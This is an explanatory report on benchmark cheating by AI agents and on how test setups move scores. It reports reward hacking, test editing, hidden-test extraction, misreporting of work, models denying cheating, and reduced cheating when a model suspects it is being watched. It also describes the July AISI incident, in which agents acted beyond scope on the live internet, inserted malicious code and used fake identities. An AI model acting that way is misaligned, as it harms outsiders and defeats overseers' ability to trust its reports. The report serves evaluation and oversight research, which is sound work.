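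The researchers compared four pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. In every pair, the later model cheated more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to have a chance to cheat.

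Evaluators often set reasoning effort to "high" to get the best performance. The researchers compared low and high effort on six models, and all six cheated more at high effort. The differences were small, and for three models they were within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. Given this evidence, evaluators can still use high effort, but if the score rises when they turn it up, that is a reason to read the attempts that newly passed.

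Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to give the model something else to do when a task was impossible. This greatly reduced cheating by the OpenAI and xAI models, but cheating by the others stayed the same or rose slightly. It worked best for the missing article, where the instruction was to skip any task the model could not do. Cheating there fell below 3% for every model except Grok, for which it fell to 7%. The remedy helped less on programming problems with a wrong test.

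The other remedy was to forbid the specific shortcut available in each setting. This lowered the cheating rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely cheated anyway. Invalid sales almost disappeared, but the programming results changed only a little. The researchers knew which shortcut to forbid because they had built the settings around it. An evaluator with a new benchmark usually doesn't know this, so a ban written in advance will probably work less well.

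### What strict warnings can cost

A warning could also make models too cautious. The severe prompt in the Dreadnode study forbids reading flag files directly, but on some hacking challenges the honest solution ends with reading the flag from a file on the target machine. A careful model might skip that last step and fail a challenge it had otherwise solved legitimately.

The data show no such loss overall. The 21 models with results for both prompts solved 174 tasks honestly under the standard prompt and 173 under the severe one. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 20 to 14, more than the four-task difference that Kouremetis and colleagues attribute to chance, but Gemini 3 Flash rose from 3 to 9. With so many models and one run of each, neither change is strong evidence about the prompt's effect.

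In the excluded run, which used the standard prompt, Grok 4.20 ended 18 of its 23 tasks within six messages. If the warning caused this, leaving the run out hides the harm that an evaluator should worry about. The warning probably wasn't the cause, since the same model worked on the tasks under the harsher prompt, but only repeated runs could settle the question.

Pass rates alone are not enough to detect this kind of harm. In the Dreadnode study, the pass rate fell by 5 points between the baseline and the severe prompt, while the solve rate rose by 8. Someone who looked only at the pass rate would have concluded that the warning made the models worse. Kouremetis and colleagues mention another hacking benchmark, CTFusion, where an instruction not to cheat cut the pass rate by 29% in relative terms. That drop could be lost cheating, lost honest work or both.

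A strict warning also reveals that the model is being tested. The severe prompt includes the sentence "This evaluation is monitored for integrity". This matters little for measuring capability as long as the model still does its best, but it is a serious problem if someone uses the low cheating rate to predict how the model will behave for a customer who writes no warning. The BlueDot participant suspects that the threat of disqualification worked because it made the model treat the rules as enforced. If so, the effect may disappear wherever the model expects nobody to check.

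The better default is therefore wording that a real client might use. The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* contains no threat and would not look odd in an ordinary office. For the billing program, an evaluator could write: "Consider at least three possible causes before you choose a repair. Use the code and the public documentation, but do not look for the expected totals. If a test contradicts the description, stop and explain why." With this prompt, the model has to consider several causes within stated limits, and it can fail honestly by reporting the contradiction.

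The evaluator should judge such a prompt by its solve rate on the development set, not its pass rate. If the transcripts still show cheating, a threat is worth trying, but the evaluator should report the threat with the score.

### When the search leaves the test

In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took actions against real people, partly because AISI had disabled filters and given them open internet access to bring out maximum capability. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the internet access was meant to let them download tools. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and counted 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test, spread across ten runs.

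Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but AISI acknowledges that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

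AISI attributes the agents' behaviour to persistent pursuit of the goal and several features of the setup. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to deceive people, but AISI had not specifically told them not to deceive people or use the internet in this way, because it had not thought that necessary for models with alignment training. The prompt also encouraged persistence. A reader's comment on *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a line telling the agent not to give up if its first approach failed and to "try different methods and tools".

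That line is ordinary advice for an agent, and it would be wrong to blame the incident on it. Of the 122 runs in the exercise, 112 had no such actions, and some agents went out of scope even when they had the correct instructions. AISI didn't compare prompts with and without the line, so its effect is unknown. The effect of the prompts is also unknown in experiments by Irregular, in which agents given common instructions, such as to be creative or to treat a task as urgent, turned to hacking after security controls blocked their work.

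Schneier, a security expert, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. That seems to describe the wording accurately, but it is a weak defence of the models, because a person hired to test a simulated network would not need a written rule against deceiving strangers. Evaluators have to plan for models that do need one, particularly when a task may be unsolvable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes another misconfigured task with no solution, in which the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems.

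AISI discovered the July incident because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. Checking the passing runs for cheating would not have revealed it because, according to the same reader's summary of the technical report, Mythos 5 did not find the flag in any of the runs where it went out of scope. Those runs would have counted as ordinary failures, and the benchmark score would have looked normal.

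AISI now plans to require evaluators to justify internet access for each test and to set detailed limits on what an agent can reach. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Eight of Dreadnode's 22 models passed at least one task by breaking a rule in the prompt, so such rules are not a reliable substitute for these measures, although they take less work. When a mistake could affect outsiders, evaluators should restrict an agent's network access before telling it to try everything.

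## Finding cheating in the runs and scoring it

A careful prompt and a restricted network reduce cheating but rarely end it, so the evaluator also has to look for it in the finished runs. Before any run starts, the evaluator writes down what counts as cheating. An automated monitor then screens the transcripts, and a comparison with hand-labelled cases shows how much it misses. Someone reads the flagged runs and a random sample of the rest. If they find a loophole, the evaluator fixes the task and reruns it for every model. The evaluator must also decide how a cheated run counts towards the score, a choice that changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol more than twentyfold.

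### Writing down what counts

A general definition of cheating leaves borderline cases. For example, CAISI counts guessing the flag in a hacking challenge from words in the prompt as an attempt to solve the task in an unintended way. When METR labelled transcripts for its own research, it kept brute-forced and hard-coded answers separate from attempts to get around a task's constraints, because people using the labels might want to treat the two groups differently. An evaluator needs a list of such cases for each benchmark.

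It also helps to record separately whether the model tried a shortcut, whether the run passed, and whether the pass depended on the shortcut, because only passes that depend on cheating inflate a score. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes to the software it was repairing, which it was not meant to see, but CAISI found no case in which the model had read the actual fix. A pass in one of those runs may still be legitimate, even though the model did something questionable.

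### Screening the transcripts

The monitor is usually another language model that reads the transcript and the rules. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a good example of a monitor prompt. The prompt numbers every command the agent ran, and the monitor returns the numbers of those that carried out a hack, so a human reviewer can go straight to the suspicious commands. The prompt lists what to look for, such as editing the grader, inventing results, hard-coding test outputs and removing hard examples from the evaluation. It also instructs the monitor not to select commands that only inspect files, and to return an empty list if the session is legitimate.

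A simpler check is to search the logs for forbidden web addresses. PaperBench, a benchmark on reproducing research papers, has its judge do this and sends the matches for review, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026). For larger searches, evaluators can use existing software. Docent and Inspect Scout both search transcripts for faults in the setup as well as for misconduct, and Docent has found benchmark tasks that no model could solve.

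A monitor can only judge what is in the record. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) tested its monitor on 90 runs from PostTrainBench, in which agents train other models. PostTrainBench had already labeled each run for whether the agent put test questions into its training data or used a forbidden model. The monitor flagged 10 of the 11 runs labeled as cheating, and missed one because the record didn't include the script that prepared the training data. With only 11 cases, the result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 59% to almost 100%. PostTrainBench also uses a language model to detect cheating, so part of the agreement may come from the two models making the same mistakes.

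### How accurate monitors are

METR's larger test, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. It includes 103 unprompted examples of models bypassing or ignoring a task's constraints. Another 1,505 runs show behaviour resembling sandbagging, and the researchers produced most of these by instructing a model to underperform. The accuracy figures come from the 2,690 transcripts that people reviewed.

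A monitor gives each run a suspicion score. The usual measure of its accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for cheating and 0.91 for sandbagging. They caught 80–90% of the bad runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones.

That sounds better than it is when cheating is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the monitor catches 85% of them while flagging 5% of the honest runs. It flags 17 cheating runs and 49 honest ones, so about three flags in four are wrong. If 200 of the runs involve cheating, it flags 170 of those and 40 honest ones, and four flags in five are right. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the total:

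estimated cheating rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

In the first case, the monitor flags 6.6% of the runs, and the formula gives (0.066 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05), or 2%. This corrects the rate but does not identify which runs to exclude from the score, so people still have to read the runs.

The detection rate may not carry over to a new model. METR found its natural examples by investigating anomalous scores, searching for keywords such as "exploit", and using some automated classification. The test therefore leaves out any subtle cheating these methods missed, and the detection rate doesn't reflect whether a monitor would catch it. METR also warns that its natural examples lack variety and that many of the prompted ones are obvious.

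The evaluator should also read runs the monitor did not flag, because some may contain cheating. In the unreviewed part of MALT, METR presumed 8,229 transcripts to be harmless but expects about 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. For a new set of results, a random sample of unflagged runs that passed the task is the most useful, because cheating missed in a failed run does not affect the score. If a sample of 100 contains no cheating, the true share among unflagged passing runs is probably below 3%.

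### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

Asking the model whether it cheated would take less work. AISI tested this in a July 2026 study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models working on its hacking tasks. Its researchers revised an automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases they had found by hand to estimate how much it missed. All five models attempted to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The rates differed between models but did not clearly rise or fall with capability, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training have a large effect.

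When researchers asked the models about their actions, the models did not consistently admit to the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model reported what it had done but said it was allowed. This could be an honest misunderstanding, and AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. A model's report of what it did is useful for scoring, but its opinion of the action matters little, and a denial doesn't show that the run was free of cheating.

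The models' visible reasoning was not reliable either. They often cheated without reasoning about it, and Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning at the step where it cheated. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

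MALT reports a similar result. Access to a model's reasoning made little difference to how well monitors detected cheating, probably because the cheating appears in the code and commands. It made a large difference for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where the output may show only a poor result. An evaluator who cannot see the reasoning can therefore still search for cheating, but will find it much harder to rule out sandbagging.

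AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them, which is about as much as any evaluator can say. The review takes time, and AISI worries that pressure to publish quickly could make it hard to do properly.

### Reading what the monitor flags

Skimming a flagged run can mislead a reviewer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher writing as peralice describes skimming runs that a grader had marked as cheating. Claude Fable 5.2's explanations seemed reasonable, so the flags looked like bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the differences changed what the solutions did. Reviewers have to check the code and the files because the model's summary may be part of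 the cheating.

Grading the saved work again also helps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking recorded passes against the transcript, the grading code and repeated runs. This can catch a pass that the benchmark's own grader does not reproduce, even if the model followed every rule. It can also catch a model that completed the task but reported something false about its work.

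### What CAISI found in its own logs

CAISI searched logs that it had originally collected for other purposes, and people confirmed every successful case it reported.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Shortcut that worked | Models that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Finding the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3 cases), o3 (1 case) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Reading a newer version of the code | o3 (2 cases) |
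| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passing the tests without a general repair | o4-mini (5 cases) |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | 15 | Affecting the target server without using the intended vulnerability | Claude Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

On SWE-bench Verified, where each model made one attempt per task, the effect was small. Counting o4-mini's five cases of cheating as failures lowers its score by 1 percentage point, and counting o3's two lowers its score by 0.4 points. On CVE-Bench, several models exploited the same few tasks. In one of them, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially designed request to put the server in an infinite loop. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data, which overwhelmed the server and passed the grader's check.

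Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in the Cybench analysis tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs on some tasks, but no guess succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models edited test files, which had no effect because the harness restores the files before grading. The rate of attempts is therefore a poor measure of how much a score is inflated, but it does show which protections are preventing cheating and what would happen if an evaluator forgot to restore the tests.

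The models in these logs date from 2024 and 2025, and CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases of cheating. The number of attempts also varied between models, so the Cybench counts do not show which models cheated at a higher rate.

### Repairing the task and running it again

When several models use the same loophole, removing it is better than correcting their scores one by one. A later version of CVE-Bench closed some of its loopholes, and CAISI planned to adopt that version. Blocking a website can also be enough. CAISI cites the company Scale AI, which caught models looking up answers on Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are hosted. When Scale AI blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%.

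Waiting for a model to reveal each flaw is slow and expensive. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, an agent that examines a benchmark before the evaluation and tries to get the highest possible score without solving any of the problems. If it succeeds, the evaluator has a working demonstration of the flaw. The paper proposes repeating the attack after each repair, since fixing one flaw may leave another.

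After repairing a task, evaluators should rerun every model on it, including those that did not cheat, because the repair may make the task harder for all of them. For example, blocking internet access also blocks documentation that a model could have used legitimately.

### Three ways to score a cheated run

Sometimes the evaluator can't do a rerun because they have lost access to the model or because nobody can find a fix. If the model passes 40 of 100 runs honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40, its score depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 passes it got by cheating.

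| Treatment of the cheated runs | Calculation | Score | Share of them the model is assumed able to solve honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40 / 100 | 40% | None |
| Count as successes | 60 / 100 | 60% | All |
| Drop | 40 / 80 | 50% | Half, as in the other 80 runs |

If q is the share of the 20 that the model could have solved honestly, its true honest score is

(40 + 20q) / 100

Each treatment amounts to a guess about q.

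Counting cheating as failure sets q to zero. This is the standard treatment and the best one for a claim about what the model did honestly, but it can greatly understate what the model can do. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, solved most of its hacking challenges once the prompt included three sentences telling it not to cheat. The 40% is too high if the monitor missed any cheating, because undetected cheated runs still count as successes.

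Counting cheating as success sets q to one, which gives an upper bound on honest performance. Anyone who publishes a pass rate without checking for cheating is in effect doing this, though few evaluators would choose to do it openly.

Dropping the runs assumes that the model cheated on tasks of average difficulty. If it cheated mostly where it was stuck, it might have solved only 2 of the 20 without cheating, and its true score would be 42% instead of 50%. Dropping runs also means that each model is scored on a different selection of tasks, so a model that cheats on all the hardest tasks would be scored only on the easier ones.

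The evaluator can measure q instead of guessing it by closing the loophole and repeating the 20 cheated runs. If the model then solves 6 of them, q is 0.3 and the score is 46%. When no rerun is possible, it is best to publish the number of cheated runs along with the 40% and the 60%, so that readers can see how much the score depends on how those runs are counted.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of treatment changed the score in this example by 20 points. It can change a time horizon much more, as METR found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

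| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The upper end of the last interval is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how the estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model honestly passes 80% of one-hour tasks. On 16-hour tasks, it passes 20% honestly, cheats on 50% and fails 30%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to success against the logarithm of task length. Counting the cheated runs as failures gives a 16-hour success rate of 20%, and the curve crosses 50% at 4 hours. Dropping them raises that rate to 40% and moves the crossing point to about 8.5 hours. Counting them as successes raises it to 70%, which makes the curve so flat that it does not reach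 50% until about 1,250 hours, far longer than any task in the test.

METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. All of them depended heavily on which runs it had identified as cheating and how it treated them. The 270-hour figure was far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate. The 11.3-hour figure came from the standard method, which assumes the model would have failed every task on which it cheated. The interval of 5 to 40 hours does not include the uncertainty in this assumption, so it makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

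METR instead based its overall judgment on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. From these, it believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI's scores might also include cheating, but undetected cheating would normally make them too high. They are therefore better evidence that the model was not exceptionally capable than they would be that it was.

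METR has since changed its tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the evaluations useful.

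Adding more long tasks should make an estimate depend less on a handful of runs, provided that models do not cheat on those too. When people score the work, there is no hidden test suite for a model to extract. But a model can still misdescribe its work, as Fable 5.2 did, so graders need to see the work itself. Grading by hand also takes far longer than running an automatic test.

### Whether an exploit shows capability

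A model arguably deserves some credit for a successful exploit. Extracting the contents of hidden tests takes skill, and someone worried about hacking should want to know that a model can do it. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o ignored the intended vulnerability and overwhelmed the server, which stopped responding. That would be enough for an attacker who only wanted the server offline.

The argument against giving GPT-4o credit is that a benchmark score is meant to measure a particular skill, and CAISI stresses that a result is useful only if it generalises beyond the test. GPT-4o flooded an undefended server, which requires much less knowledge than building an exploit for a specific flaw, and traffic limits would probably have stopped the attack.

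The problem is especially clear with time horizons. Honest work gets harder as tasks get longer, but finding the answer file for a 20-hour task may be no harder than finding one for a 20-minute task. If an evaluator counts both honest work and cheating as successes, the time horizon no longer measures how much work the model can do. The 270-hour estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which counts exploits as successes, is therefore poor evidence that the model could complete a 270-hour project.

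Exploits show capability, but usually not the capability the benchmark is named for. Evaluators should exclude them from the main score and report separately what the model did, how difficult it was and whether it would work outside the test. A security agency may find that report more important than the score.

### Why uncorrected rankings are biased

Cheating can change how models rank as well as inflate their scores, because some models cheat far more often than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which ran models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

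Those percentages cannot be subtracted from a benchmark score. Gray Swan's definition includes crossing boundaries for reasons unrelated to finding an answer, as in one scenario where an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Rates also depend on how tempting the shortcuts are, so each benchmark needs its own count.

Suppose a second model passes 45 of its 100 runs honestly and never cheats, so it scores 45% under all three treatments. The model in the earlier example scores 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are dropped, and 60% if they count as successes. The second model therefore ranks higher only when cheating counts as failure. When cheating counts as success, it ranks lower only because it followed the rules, which is the unfairness that CAISI warns about.

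An audit of public agent leaderboards found cheating in the runs of a first-place entry. Correcting for it lowered the entry's score from 81.8% to about 71.7% and its rank from 1st to 14th. Scores near the top of a leaderboard are often so close that even a correction of 2 or 3 points could change the winner.

A low detected cheating rate may also mean that a model hides its cheating well. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough to get caught, and said it could become more concerned if later models showed much less visible misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. There is some evidence for this concern in Fable 5.2, whose cheating rate in one of peralice's tests fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its predecessor's rate barely changed. The experiments took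 only a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative. Still, when one model has a much lower cheating rate than another, the evaluator should read a larger sample of its unflagged passes before concluding that it deserves its ranking.

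## How far the test setup alone moves a score

Two evaluators can follow good practice, catch every case of cheating and still report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. To measure the setup's effect on scores, researchers keep the model and tasks fixed and change something else, such as the prompt, scaffold, hardware or hosting company.

### Shifts and interactions

Some setup changes raise every model's score by about the same amount. Suppose model A scores 60% on the 100 software projects with a plain scaffold, and model B scores 52%. If a more elaborate scaffold adds 10 points to each, A still leads by 8 points when both models use the same scaffold. But someone who compared A's 60% under the plain scaffold with B's 62% under the elaborate one would wrongly rank B first.

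Other changes help one model more than another, which statisticians call an interaction. In this invented example, the interaction reverses the ranking:

| | Plain scaffold | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 64% |
| Model B | 52% | 70% |

The size of the interaction is the difference between the two gains:

(70 − 52) − (64 − 60) = 14 points

The order changes because 14 is larger than A's original lead of 8. Giving both models the same scaffold doesn't settle which is better, because the answer depends on which scaffold they share.

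Interactions are hard to measure because they combine four scores, each with its own error. If every score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the interaction has a standard error of √4 × 5, or 10 points. With errors that large, one run of each combination would not be enough to establish the 14-point interaction in the table.

### How much identical runs differ

Scores vary even between identical runs, and any effect of the setup has to stand out against that variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured it with 120 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to real software projects. Scores from ten identical runs of one setup varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, according to a summary in Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026). Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation and sometimes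 increased it.

Detecting small effects therefore takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate from the same data of about 9 runs for a 2-point gain and about 36 for a 1-point gain. Most of the experiments below used one to three runs.

### Prompts and sampling settings

Epoch AI compared how four software libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Two of the four libraries' prompts tell the model to think step by step, and the default temperature is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the library. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated a single implementation, so the prompt may have had no effect.

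An older set of models showed a clear effect. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven benchmarks from HELM, a Stanford project whose leaderboard usually gives every model the same fixed prompt. They compared HELM's plain prompt with four alternatives, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and two that software had optimised. With the best prompt for each model, scores rose by an average of 6 points, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Three of the changes were:

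| Benchmark | HELM's prompt | Best prompt for each model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | o3 Mini 77.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% | o3 Mini 78.4%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 80.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0%, GPT-4o 81.1% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.2%, GPT-4o 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini 34.0%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 21.0% | o3 Mini 34.7%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35.3% |

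The change on MMLU-Pro could be due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. On MedCalc-Bench, a better prompt raised Claude's score by 14.3 points and o3 Mini's by 0.7, which turned a 13-point lead for o3 Mini into a 0.6-point lead for Claude. Claude's final lead is too small to be meaningful, but the difference between the two models' gains is large.

Choosing the best prompt by its score on the test questions slightly inflates the average gain. But the step-by-step prompt alone raised the average from 60.5% to 66.2%, so most of the gain is real. The optimised prompts added almost nothing more.

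The step-by-step prompt also explains why the rankings changed. Of the six models, only o3 Mini reasoned without being prompted to, and it gained the least overall. HELM's plain prompt had put the others at a disadvantage. The effect would probably be smaller on current flagship models, which reason by default. Prompts may still matter for particular kinds of task. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, which reproduced four benchmarks, reports that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points, raising it on some types of task and lowering it on others.

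### Scaffolds

Changing the scaffold, which several of these papers call a harness, has produced some of the largest reported differences and some of the smallest. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that it moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, by up to 15. Epoch AI concluded that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a still larger difference. GAIA tests general assistance with questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI attempted 139 of these questions three times under each of three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a scaffold that made the model write a plan and then carry it out, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. On the harder questions,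 Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role scaffold.

That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. These crashes ended about a fifth of Opus's runs on the harder questions under the two planning scaffolds. If they count as failures, the difference is 14 points. As with cheated runs, both excluding the crashed runs and counting them as failures involve guessing what the model would otherwise have done, so the true difference is probably between 14 and 28 points.

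It is also unclear how much of this comes from the planning. ReAct had no text editor, and it had a web browser instead of the search tool that the two planning scaffolds had. Those two scaffolds shared a set of tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, so the tools may explain much of the gap. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which probably gave a planning scaffold more room to help.

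The evidence that scaffolds affected the models differently is stronger. On the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro but 6 for GPT-5.5. Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The prediction failed because Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most on the harder questions.

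Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found much smaller differences. They ran two models on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro under three open-source scaffolds, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. The system prompts were nearly identical, and each run was limited to 15 minutes. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 0 to 8 points. Even the largest difference, between 38% and 46% for MiniMax M2.5, had a 95% interval from 0 to 18 points.

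Token use varied far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many, although the two scored 48% and 50%. Part of this gap may come from differences in how tokens were counted, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. Goose's total is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that sends the model the conversation so far on every turn. If even a quarter of the gap is real, a token budget that is ample under one scaffold could end most runs early under another.

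### Why the scaffold studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is noise. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds that people use for real work (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%.

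A single run can make noise look like a scaffold effect. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice on 445 easier tasks with each of three scaffolds. In the first run, the three scores were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, the model scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a difference that would have passed a significance test if that had been the only run. Over both runs, no difference between scaffolds was significant.

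Reporting only the gap between the best and worst scaffold adds to the problem, because that gap can never be negative. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the gap will still average more than 8 points. Reporting the largest gap among several models inflates the figure further.

The studies also changed different parts of the setup. All the coding scaffolds give the model a command line, which can replace most other tools. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools changed Claude Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks by no more than one task. Removing a tool lowers the score far more when nothing can replace it. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that o4-mini's score on MatSciBench, a set of materials science problems, fell from 74% to 38% without tools.

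A scaffold can also score poorly because its connection to the benchmark is incomplete. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five scaffolds whose scores with one model spanned 27 points. In that study, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

Finally, the effect depends on the model. This table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks four of Liu and Han's models solved, averaged over the one to three runs of each combination:

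| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 23.5 | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |

HY4-Preview scores 4.5 tasks higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with mini-SWE-agent and 4.5 lower with OpenCode. An evaluator could therefore put either model ahead by choosing the scaffold, although 45 tasks are too few to be sure that the pattern would hold. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the other three models by at least nine tasks regardless of scaffold. Interactions of this size between model and scaffold can reorder models with similar scores but not models that are far apart.

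Some interactions between model and scaffold have a simple cause. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two scaffolds on the larger set of tasks. When a response reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. With OpenCode, 34 of the model's runs ended because a response reached the limit, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit improved the results, but not by enough to rule out chance. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another.

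The evidence is mixed on whether a model does best in its own developer's scaffold. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on AI research tasks, found that Kimi's average score was higher in its developer's scaffold than in Claude Code in all four task categories, by up to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Anthropic's Opus scored about the same in the company's own Claude Code as in OpenCode in three of the four. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared developers' scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's scaffold and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, but either difference could be due to chance.

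For Opus, that small average combined two large and opposite effects. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from existing software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 contest problems, and

(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2 points

Arjmandi divided the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and 19 problems is a very small sample, so the pattern needs a new test. Still, the pattern shows that a small average effect can hide large ones. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in Claude Code and Codex and likewise found that the scaffold's effect depended on the model and the field.

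### Memory and processors

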